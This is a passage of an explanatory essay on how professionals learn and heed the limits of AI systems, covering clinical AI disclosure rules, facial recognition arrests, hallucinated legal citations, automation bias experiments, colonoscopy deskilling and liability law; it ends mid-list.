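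The results varied widely by guideline. The briefs supplied only 18 per cent of the items on the ML Test Score, but that is a checklist for engineers, and most of it is of little use to a doctor. They did best, at 74 per cent, on the Model Facts label, which is meant for clinicians. The brief for the sepsis model scored 71 per cent on that label and 47 per cent on model cards, another common format. The headline figure therefore makes the briefs look less useful to doctors than they were, though they still lacked about a quarter of the items on the clinicians' label. They also lacked information other than accuracy figures, since the median rose only to 57 per cent when the reviewers excluded the items on accuracy.

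Audits like this one measure completeness, which is easier to score than clarity. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, which covers products approved in Japan, coded each item as present or absent. A limit could be coded as present and still be hard to apply, perhaps because a reader has to piece it together from two sections, as in Panama.

Vague wording can also cause a failure at the second step. According to The Washington Post, the manual for the facial recognition program used in St. Louis says officers need a "high quality" image to get accurate candidates. Four blocks can be counted, but an officer cannot tell from the words "high quality" whether a grainy photograph is good enough.

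### The US rule on source attributes

For a short time, US regulation required designers to complete the second step for some tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a programme that certifies electronic record systems. In a rule finalised in late 2023, it required developers of certified systems to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). These are standard facts about how the tool was built, validated and maintained. They include its intended use, out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Developers had until the end of 2024 to offer users this information in plain language, on screen or through a link.

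The rule required developers to disclose information but did not require anyone to read it. ONC seems to have realised that the information might not reach doctors by itself. In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), it encouraged doctors to tell their managers and suppliers, "show me the source attributes!"

In December 2025 the office, by then renamed ASTP/ONC, proposed to abolish the requirement. ASTP/ONC (2025) wrote that it had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened a source attribute since the start of the year. Developers had told it that most clinical users lacked the time or the technical background. The office had predicted that the policy could save up to $3 billion over ten years through better sepsis models alone, but now concluded that the benefits had not appeared. It also gave reasons unrelated to whether users read the attributes,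 including the burden on developers and a presidential order to remove barriers to AI.

This is weak evidence that nobody read the attributes. Record systems can log which pages users open, but the office cited no counts from such logs. The attributes had been available for less than a year, hardly enough time for researchers to study their use and publish results. The office's information about clinicians' habits came from the developers, who had to bear the cost of the rule.

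The documentation was also intended for people other than doctors at the bedside. The same certification criterion, set out in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), required the software to let "a limited set of identified users" choose which tools to activate. Those users could protect patients even if no doctor opened the page, for example by reading that a score was unsuitable for children and keeping it off the children's ward.

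Still, the developers are probably right that few busy clinicians read this material. If a hospital ran 20 predictive tools, a doctor would have 620 attributes to read, and more whenever a tool changed. If most doctors have neither the time nor the background to learn these attributes, the FSMB's expectation that they will know them is a poor basis for judging any one doctor.

The proposal, which also covered many other subjects, drew more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). The American Hospital Association asked the office to keep the decision-support criterion as it was. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. The comparison suggests that disclosing the attributes could help even if few users read them, because a food manufacturer that must print the salt content has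 a reason to reduce it even if most shoppers never look.

ONC, which has since gone back to its old name, published the final rule on 28 October 2026. It dropped many of its other proposed cuts but removed every source-attribute requirement and the developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026. According to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), hospitals and clinicians had objected that it would leave them to vet AI tools themselves. ONC has said that it may return to AI oversight in a later rule. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) advises developers to check their remaining obligations under customer contracts, FDA requirements and anti-discrimination laws. A hospital that wants a list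 of out-of-scope uses would be wise to ask for it in the contract.

A simple, unannounced survey could measure the third and fourth steps directly by asking doctors who use a sepsis score which patients it is meant for and how many of its alarms are false. ASTP/ONC relied on no such survey. Even a doctor who had read the answers might not think of them in time, like the second officer in Norman's simulator session.

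Some limits are so short and plain that the second step is hardly in dispute. For example, a facial recognition match is only a lead, and a chatbot's answers may be false.

### Arrests on a match alone

In December 2020, two men beat a security guard on a railway platform outside St. Louis. Months later, a transit detective, Matthew Shute, took a still from a blurry video, showing a man in a hood and surgical mask, and uploaded it to the local facial recognition program. The program returned several names anyway, and Shute began to build a case against one of the people named, Christopher Gatlin.

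The city's policy describes such results as "nonscientific" and tells officers not to use them as the sole basis for any decision. The only other evidence came from the victim, who had a brain injury and had said he remembered almost nothing. When officers showed him six photographs, he put Gatlin's aside and pointed to another man. He then wavered, and settled on Gatlin after a detective prompted him to imagine the two men in a stocking cap. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail. In February 2024 a judge ruled that prosecutors could not use the identification, and they dropped the charges the next month.

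The Washington Post found 75 police departments that use facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. The records from 17 departments lacked enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the other 23 departments had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own written policies.

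Of the 23 departments with usable records, 15 had made such an arrest, or 65 per cent. The share among all 40 could be anywhere from 38 per cent, if none of the other 17 had made one, to 80 per cent, if all of them had. Departments that keep good records may also be more careful than the rest.

Also, the figure describes departments, so it cannot be turned into a share of arrests. A department that ran a thousand searches and made one bad arrest counts the same as a department that never looked for other evidence. In January 2025, the newspaper knew of at least eight wrongful arrests. The ACLU's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists later ones, including those of Angela Lipps in July 2025 and Beau Burgess that August. Nobody knows the real total, since police rarely disclose that they used the software and most states do not explicitly require them to.

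Some of these officers may have thought they were obeying the rule that a match needs corroboration, but misunderstood what counts as corroboration. Several departments told the newspaper that an officer can judge whether two photographs show the same person. In other cases, police showed the suspect's photograph to a witness and treated the answer as confirmation. Neither the officer's judgment nor the witness's answer is independent evidence, because the software has already searched hundreds of thousands of faces for one that looks like the culprit's. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, told the newspaper that a witness will naturally pick such a person from a line-up.

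Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* concludes that the police are the weak point. This is largely right about the arrests. Officers could have cleared most of the eight people by checking alibis, comparing tattoos or following up fingerprints, without knowing anything about the software. The conclusion is less convincing for the search that led to Gatlin, because the program accepted a half-covered face and returned names for it. A message that the image was too poor would have reminded the detective of the manual when it mattered.

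### Citations that do not exist

Chatbots sometimes produce citations to nonexistent court decisions, complete with names and dates. Lawyers can easily learn of this limit, because the leading chatbots display a short notice that their answers may contain mistakes, and they can check a citation in a legal database within minutes.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a public database of legal cases in which filings contained AI hallucinations. It contained 1,545 cases on 4 June 2026, according to the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and 2,184 on 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill AI, an increase of about five a day. In 2023, when the first such case made headlines, the programmer Simon Willison suspected that the story would "inoculate" many lawyers against the mistake. He called that assumption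 naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), a post about the database.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It leaves out mere allegations, so it also misses any false citation that nobody noticed. A party may be someone without a lawyer, so the total is not a count of professionals.

Without a denominator, the growth tells us little about how careful lawyers are. The count $C$ depends on the number of filings that people draft with AI, $N$, the share of those that reach the court with an invented citation, $r$, and the share of these that a court notices and writes about, $d$:

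$$C = N \times r \times d$$

If the use of AI doubled while the error rate fell by a quarter, the count of cases would still rise by half, even though lawyers had become more careful. The error rate itself is as uncertain as its trend. Suppose that Americans had filed a million documents drafted with AI and that courts noticed half of the invented citations. The 1,492 American cases would then imply an error rate of about 0.3 per cent. If there were only 50,000 such documents and courts noticed one in ten, the rate would be about 30 per cent. Both pairs of assumptions are hypothetical, and the database does not show which is closer to the truth.

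A judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse", according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge still granted part of the lawyer's motion, and Charlotin told AFP that lawyers sometimes win despite invented citations because they are right about the law. Judge Linda Kevins of New York complained in January that such errors waste the court's time and may harm the reputation of the judges whose names appear on the fake opinions.

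UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida has changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Lawyers learn nothing new about chatbots from this rule, but it might help with the fourth step, because they have to think about the limit each time they file.

Lawyers may also know the limits of one tool and misjudge those of another. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found false or unsupported answers from specialised legal research programs at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. These programs retrieve real documents before they write an answer, so a lawyer who has given up general chatbots for one of them might reasonably believe that she has solved the problem.

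### Careless individuals

A defender of the designers could reply that these people are careless and that most professionals respect the limits. This may well be true of lawyers. The United States has more than a million of them, so even if every American case in the database concerned a different lawyer, the cases would involve only about one lawyer in a thousand. But many lawyers do not use AI for their filings, and courts do not catch every error, so the share of AI-using lawyers who disregard the limits could be much higher.

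The reply fits the police less well. A single officer can put a department on the newspaper's list, but 15 departments out of 23 is a lot for a problem confined to a few individuals. Their superiors sometimes defended arrests based on uncorroborated matches. Officers in Florence, Kentucky, made such arrests in four cases, one of which ended in a guilty plea, and the local prosecutor said that officers must be allowed to use common sense. The St. Louis County police told the newspaper that they train officers to find corroborating evidence and that a supervisor reviews any case in which facial recognition contributes to an arrest. If that review existed in 2021, it did not prevent Gatlin's arrest. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) blames institutions for the arrests, which seems fairer than blaming either the software company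 or the detectives alone.

Suppose, though, that the reply is right and 99 lawyers in 100 check every citation. The one who doesn't can hardly claim that the court expected too much of her, so she is more to blame than she would be if few lawyers checked. But the system's designer could still predict that some users wouldn't check, so a safeguard that is easy to add is no less worthwhile.

### Ignorance or disregard

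The remedy depends on why people exceed a limit. Training helps those who never learned it, and a reminder helps those who forgot it, but neither helps much when someone knows the limit and ignores it.

Evidence gathered after an accident rarely settles whether the professional knew the system's limits. At the hearing in February 2024, Shute told Gatlin's lawyer that he did not believe his steps were a reliable way to identify a suspect. He may have known that in 2021 and gone ahead anyway, or learned it over the next two and a half years. Some officers left facial recognition out of their reports or described it vaguely. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* notes that they often meant to obscure its use, which suggests that somebody knew a match alone would look weak in court. But some forces recommended vague language, so an individual officer may only have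 been following that advice. Courts that sanction lawyers have little need to find out what the lawyer knew, since ignorance is no excuse.

Better evidence would have to come from observing users before anything goes wrong. The two explanations predict different results:

| Observation | If users do not know the limit | If they know it and disregard it |
|---|---|---|
| A surprise question about the limit | Most cannot state it | Most state it correctly |
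| A reminder on the screen at the moment of use | Far fewer breaches | Little change |
| Notice that a supervisor will check some cases | Little change at first | Far fewer breaches |
| Which cases users check | No link with the chance of getting caught | More checking where somebody else is likely to look |

Someone who knew the limit but forgot it would answer the question correctly and also respond to the reminder. Misunderstanding is harder to detect. To detect it, the question would have to ask about examples, such as whether a witness's choice from a line-up counts as independent evidence.

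A police force or a large law firm could run the middle two tests as a randomised trial, much as the hospitals in Philadelphia did with their drug alert. It would need separate groups for the reminder and the notice, because users may take any message on the screen as a sign that somebody is watching. The trial should also record workload. If an officer with forty open cases skips a check he knows about, he is disregarding the limit, but his department contributed to that decision.

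If most breaches turned out to involve professionals ignoring limits they knew about, clearer manuals would prevent few of them, and organisations would have to require staff to complete the check before moving to the next step. Detroit accepted a similar rule in June 2024, when it settled with Robert Williams, whom its officers had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition search. The city paid him $300,000 and agreed that officers must collect independent evidence against a suspect identified by AI before they ask for an arrest warrant.

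## Do professionals catch wrong advice?

A doctor can know every documented limit of a system and still accept a wrong answer from it, because no manual lists the wrong answers in advance. Anyone who blames her for the result assumes that she could have noticed the error. Researchers test that assumption by giving professionals advice that contains errors, either planted by the researchers or made by an error-prone system, and counting how often they accept the errors.

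Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the user follows wrong advice, as the physicists in Panama did when they set the beam for the time the software calculated. In an error of omission, the user misses something the system failed to flag, such as a tumour on a scan.

People also make such mistakes without any software, so a fair experiment needs the same cases with correct advice, with wrong advice and with none. Call the share of right answers $a_+$ with correct advice, $a_-$ with wrong advice and $a_0$ with no advice. If the system is right in a share $q$ of cases, it changes average accuracy by

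$$q(a_+ - a_0) - (1-q)(a_0 - a_-)$$

Suppose doctors answer 70 per cent of cases correctly on their own, 90 per cent with correct advice and 40 per cent with wrong advice. Correct advice raises their accuracy by 20 points and wrong advice lowers it by 30, so the system helps on average if it is right more than 60 per cent of the time. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, they gain 15 points overall, despite a strong automation bias. An experiment that compared only correct and wrong advice would show a gap of 50 points, of which 20 would come from lacking correct advice and 30 from deferring to wrong advice.

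### Following wrong advice

Pathologists often have to estimate the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample. Direct DNA sequencing needs a share of at least 25 per cent. If the pathologist's estimate is too high, the laboratory may run the test on too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation that matters for treatment.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to make this estimate for 20 images. Two weeks later, the participants estimated the same images with an AI's figure on the screen. The AI was a working program whose cell counts were very accurate for about half the images and quite inaccurate for the rest.

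Without a time limit, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 when they used the AI. But in 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7 per cent, an expert followed the AI from the correct side to the wrong side of the 25 per cent threshold, which decides whether a sample is fit for sequencing. Experts followed the AI from the wrong side to the correct one in only 29 estimates.

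The 7 per cent is a share of all 560 estimates, including many in which the expert could not have abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one, because the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. If such a switch was possible in only 140 of them, for example, the experts took the bad advice in 27 per cent of those cases. On the other hand, no group estimated the images twice without the AI, so some of the 38 switches may be ordinary inconsistency between one estimate and the next.

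Rosbach and colleagues also measured how strongly the AI's figure pulled on the experts. They fitted the final estimate $F$ to the expert's own earlier estimate $I$ and the AI's figure $A$, with a constant $c$:

$$F = c + 0.55\,I + 0.44\,A$$

When the AI's figure was 20 points higher, the final estimate was about 9 points higher. That could push a pathologist over the threshold when her own estimate would have been 20 per cent. Psychologists call this anchoring. It can be reasonable, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates is sensible. But the experts also moved towards the AI's figure when it was poor, though not as far. They seem to have sensed that some figures were doubtful but still let them influence their estimates.

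Doctors who consult a chatbot have less evidence to work from than a pathologist looking at cells. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as conventional sources. Half of the doctors got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, called for errors that a trained doctor could identify.

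About 70 per cent of the doctors in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician. Assessors who did not know which group a doctor was in gave the doctors' reasoning an average score of 84.9 per cent in the group with error-free recommendations and 73.3 per cent in the group with some flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If those averages cover all six cases, and the correct recommendations helped both groups equally, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the three cases with flawed recommendations.

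However, the trial had no comparison group of doctors working without recommendations. A doctor who ignored the chatbot on a flawed case would also have scored lower than a colleague who had received the right answer. Deference to the errors therefore explains only part of the 14-point difference, and the trial cannot show how much.

The same gap weakens a more dramatic result from 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced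 readers did better, at 82.3 and 45.5 per cent, but still misrated more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes an experiment in which 223 health professionals made simulated diagnoses. They were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. The review also reports that correct advice raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold. This presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10 per cent cannot rise tenfold.

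This has harmed actual patients too. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. They did not accept it in the other three quarters, probably in large part because clinicians can read the tracing themselves.

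All of these experiments concern errors of commission. Omission is harder to study, because the researcher has to show that the person would have seen the missing thing without the system. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites two experiments that come close to showing this. In one, doctors' eyes moved less during a bowel examination when software marked growths for them. In the other, physicians reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. The doctors in Shanghai who kept prescribing double doses of a nasal spray while the checking program gave no alert may also have made errors of omission, though nobody knows how many they would have caught without the program.

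### Rare errors, haste and costly checks

Better systems can be harder to supervise. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people monitor highly reliable systems poorly and become less vigilant over time when errors are rare. Each hour of checking also finds fewer errors. If a check takes three minutes and the system errs once in 20 cases, a physicist who checks everything finds one error per hour. If it errs once in 1,000 cases, she finds one every 50 hours. A manager who sees weeks of checks find nothing will be tempted to stop paying for them, even though each remaining error may be as dangerous as before.

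Few experiments make errors as rare as they are in practice. Qazi and colleagues put errors into half the cases, and Dratsch and colleagues into 30 per cent of the later mammograms, because a trial with one error per 1,000 cases would need an enormous number of cases. Participants who see so many errors are more likely to grow suspicious than a doctor at work, so the experiments may understate the bias. They may also overstate it, since no patient suffers if a participant is careless.

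Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure by giving the experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The experts abandoned correct answers for wrong ones equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times out of 280 in each condition. But they gave the AI's figure more weight when they were rushed. When they abandoned a correct answer, their estimates were also further from the truth with the countdown, by 27.8 points on average compared with 19.4 without it. With so few cases and such scattered estimates, this difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also acknowledge that a countdown is a poor imitation of a long list of waiting patients.

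According to *Cognitive reshaping*, people defer more when advice is hard to verify, and trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often than others. Making a check easy is not enough, because the physicists in the Panama accident skipped a calculation that took minutes. A hospital can require that calculation. But if checking a diagnosis means working through the whole case again, a hospital that required it every time would save no time by using the system. AHRQ notes the irony that clinicians may have to review AI output less carefully to get the workload reduction their employers bought it for.

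Feeling certain is not a reliable sign that a professional can skip checking the advice. The pathology experts were more confident with the AI than without it, and they relied on it most for the images where they felt most confident in their aided estimates. When they were more confident in their unaided estimates, they relied on the AI slightly less.

### Ignoring good advice

Professionals also reject advice that would have helped them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases with or without access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with the model had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than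 the doctors without it, so the doctors who had access would have done much better by copying its answers.

This does not prove that they saw good advice and refused it, because some may have asked the model narrow questions or used it only to confirm a diagnosis they already had. The pathology experiment is more direct evidence, because everyone saw the AI's figure. Its experts seemed reluctant to accept a figure that contradicted their first judgement, whether the AI was right or wrong. They moved to the AI's side of the 25 per cent threshold in only 67 of 560 estimates.

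The same people, in the same experiment, trusted the AI too much in some cases and too little in others. The useful question is therefore whether professionals accept good advice more readily than bad, rather than whether they trust systems too much in general. Even that question may be too narrow for designers, because *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that measures of trust and acceptance often fail to capture when advice is useful to a clinician.

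Ignoring good advice does more harm as systems improve. According to Medical Economics, the main claim of an essay in the medical journal JAMA is that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together. If that is right, a professional who overrules such a system is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one. But the comparison depends on written cases that give the professional and the system all the relevant information. A doctor at the bedside may have information that the system lacks, for example that somebody entered the wrong age.

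Any remedy that makes people more suspicious of advice will look successful in an experiment where half the advice is wrong, but it might do harm in a hospital where 98 per cent of the advice is right. Researchers therefore also need to report how it affects people's use of correct advice.

### What helps

Training is the usual recommendation. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of it, far more than most hospitals could provide for one tool, and the flawed advice still lowered their scores. The trial shows that training does not solve the problem, but it cannot show whether training reduces it, because every doctor had taken the course and untrained doctors might have done worse. General warnings take much less time, but a 20-hour course on the limits of language models includes many of them, so a one-line notice under a chatbot's answer is unlikely to do more than the course.

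Training may work better if people experience failures instead of hearing about them. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some participants see a diagnostic aid fail while they learned to run a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. These participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely. The experiment had only 24 participants, all of them students rather than working operators. A hospital could copy the method cheaply by including known errors in its practice cases. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a similar pilot, in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then worked through an exercise with a chatbot. Results from students this early in their training can't show how practising doctors would respond.

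Holding people accountable for their decisions helped in the flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick that Cummings describes, but its participants were also students. Doctors already expect to answer for their decisions, so more accountability might add little. It could also lead them to ignore good advice, because ignoring a tool is easier to defend if it has a reputation for errors.

Evidence from professionals suggests that explanations do not reliably help them catch wrong advice, even though seeing a system's reasons should make a bad one easier to spot. The pathology experts could see which cells the program had detected, along with example images that illustrated its reasoning, and some of them still abandoned correct answers. In an experiment by Naiseh and colleagues (2023), medical professionals approved or rejected prescriptions on a realistic mock-up with four kinds of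 explanation. Lu's *Clinical decision support*, an entry in a library of research methods, notes that explanations can introduce a risk of over-reliance. *Cognitive reshaping* reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

An explanation probably helps only if it contains something the user can check against the case. If a program outlines a cluster of inflammatory cells and counts them as tumour, a pathologist can see the mistake. A paragraph of plausible medical reasoning gives a doctor much less to test and may persuade her just as well when the conclusion is wrong.

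Forcing functions make the user think before accepting advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them on 199 lay participants who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. One design made participants decide before seeing the advice, another made them wait for it, and the third made them ask for it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply received a suggestion with an explanation, but they still followed some. They also disliked the designs that worked best, which is a drawback in a hospital, where staff find ways round tools that slow them down.

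It is uncertain how far this applies to professionals. The pathology experts had recorded their own answers before they saw the AI's, as a forcing function would require, and their final estimates still moved nearly halfway towards the AI's. But they saw the AI's answers two weeks later and may have forgotten their own. A doctor who has just typed in her diagnosis might be less willing to change it, including when the system is right.

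The most encouraging result from professionals comes from a trial that gave doctors information about each recommendation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 AI-trained doctors who diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, plus a rating and a coloured traffic light for the recommendation in front of them. The rating averaged the verdicts of three language models from different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

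Because the doctors got both aids together, the trial cannot show which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because the general accuracy figure was the same for every case and so could not help doctors pick out the wrong recommendations. The light also takes more resources, because three further models must review every recommendation. It has a weakness that follows from the layered-check arithmetic. If the other models make the same mistake as the first, a doctor will see a green light beside a wrong answer and may trust that answer more than she would have without any light.

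### Loss of skill

All these measures assume that the professional could work out the right answer herself if she tried, but regular use of a system may erode that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the camera moves.

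Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopies at the end of 2021. After that, it was switched on or off automatically according to the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. At the earlier rate, they would have found at least one in about 184 of the 648 later patients, instead of 145.

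In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of similar software. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, in the same months | After AI was removed |
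|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not studied |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not studied | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not studied | 36.3% |

The Polish study was observational. The researchers used past records and had no comparison centres that never adopted AI, so any other change around the turn of the year could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have hurried.

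The drop in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they lacked the reason for the colonoscopy for more than a third of the patients, and had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Detection also fell most at the centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7 per cent, and an unusually high rate tends to fall back on its own.

A further reason for caution is that the rate with AI switched on, 25.3 per cent, was also lower than the unaided rate before AI, although the difference could be due to chance. Different patients or a faster pace would lower both later rates. Loss of skill could also lower both if the software made up for only part of the loss, so the figures do not establish the cause.

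Even if AI caused the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when the software was off. A department might reverse such a lapse of attention quickly.

The Norwegian results fit this reading. After the software was removed, the experienced doctors detected polyps about as often as they had before using it. The confidence interval allows for a fall in the detection rate from 28 to about 23 per cent, so a modest loss of skill remains possible. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that any harm may fade when exposure stops. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

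The worry for beginners is that they may never acquire the skill. The less experienced Norwegians did better with the software and showed no significant loss afterwards, though three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with such software later did better on measures of quality, but the study included only six doctors. These results are mildly reassuring about software that points to something the doctor can then inspect. They provide little evidence about systems that produce a finished diagnosis, which leave a trainee less to practise.

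### Knowing that a system errs and knowing when

A doctor can know that a system makes mistakes without knowing which of its answers are wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, distinguishes between how well a person can tell wrong answers from right ones and how much evidence she needs before she becomes suspicious. A general warning can change how easily she becomes suspicious without making her any better at telling the answers apart.

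Take 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Suppose a doctor doubts 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones. She then doubts 30 wrong recommendations and 95 right ones. After a warning she becomes more suspicious and doubts 80 per cent of the wrong ones. If her ability to tell them apart has not changed, the standard version of the theory implies that she will now doubt about 24 per cent of the right ones too:

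| | Wrong recommendations doubted | Right recommendations doubted | Chance that a doubted one is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 30 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 24% |
| After the warning | 40 of 50 | 228 of 950 | 15% |

Whether the warning was worthwhile depends on whether she can check the recommendations she doubts. If she can settle each doubt with a three-minute calculation, she catches ten more errors and spends less than seven hours on the 133 extra false alarms. If she can't check and overrules every recommendation she doubts, she rejects 133 more correct recommendations to avoid ten more wrong ones.

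The experiments suggest that professionals have some ability to tell wrong advice from right. The pathology experts gave poor figures less weight, and experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did. But the doctors in Pakistan knew that chatbots err and still did worse with the flawed recommendations, and AI-trained doctors did best when they had a separate signal about each case. Knowing that a system errs gives a professional good reason to check its advice, but to tell when it has erred, she also needs independent evidence about the case and time to use it.

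## How liability law and contracts divide responsibility

A patient who is hurt because a professional did not notice that a system's advice was wrong can usually seek compensation in two ways. She can sue the professional, or the professional's employer, for negligence, and she can sue the designer for supplying a defective product. She can bring both claims at once.

To win a negligence claim, an injured person must prove that the professional owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable colleague would have, and thereby caused the injury. Doctors clearly owe their patients this duty, so disputes are usually about how much care was reasonable and what caused the harm.

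Prictor (2022), in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, works through an example under Australian law, adapted from an American case report. A program recommends a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, for heart attack patients who are not already taking one. Its drug database lists some medicines only as "alpha and beta blockers", but the engineer assumed they also appeared under "beta blockers". The program therefore recommends a second beta blocker for a patient who already takes one of these medicines. The doctor prescribes it, and the patient dies of an overdose three days later.

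A court would ask how likely such an error was and how hard it would have been to check the patient's medication record. Prictor expects the doctor to lose, because respected colleagues are unlikely to testify that relying entirely on a program is competent practice. She also cites a survey in which 93 per cent of chief medical information officers reported at least one malfunction in such systems. A patient could use that figure to argue that the designer tested the system poorly, but it also makes it hard for the doctor to claim that the error was unforeseeable.

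Suing the designer for negligence is harder, in Prictor's view, because the patient must first show that a firm she never dealt with owed her a duty of care. A product liability claim offers another way to reach the designer. Lawyers distinguish three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the design in a particular item, such as a corrupted copy of a program. It is rare in software, because copies are normally identical.
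- A design defect is present in every copy. The families in Panama could have argued that accepting a crossed outline was one.
- A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger that the maker knew of or should have known of.

In many legal systems, strict liability means that the maker of a defective product has to pay even if it was careful. It is uncertain whether this applies to software in the United States. According to Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023), most American decisions suggest that intangible things like computerised information are not products. But *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) reports that in May 2025 a federal court held that a chatbot can be a product for a design claim, despite disclaimers in its terms of service. The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeal court could review the ruling.

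### The learned intermediary doctrine

American designers of medical software often invoke the learned intermediary doctrine, which courts developed for prescription drugs. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A drug maker has a duty to warn about its product's risks.
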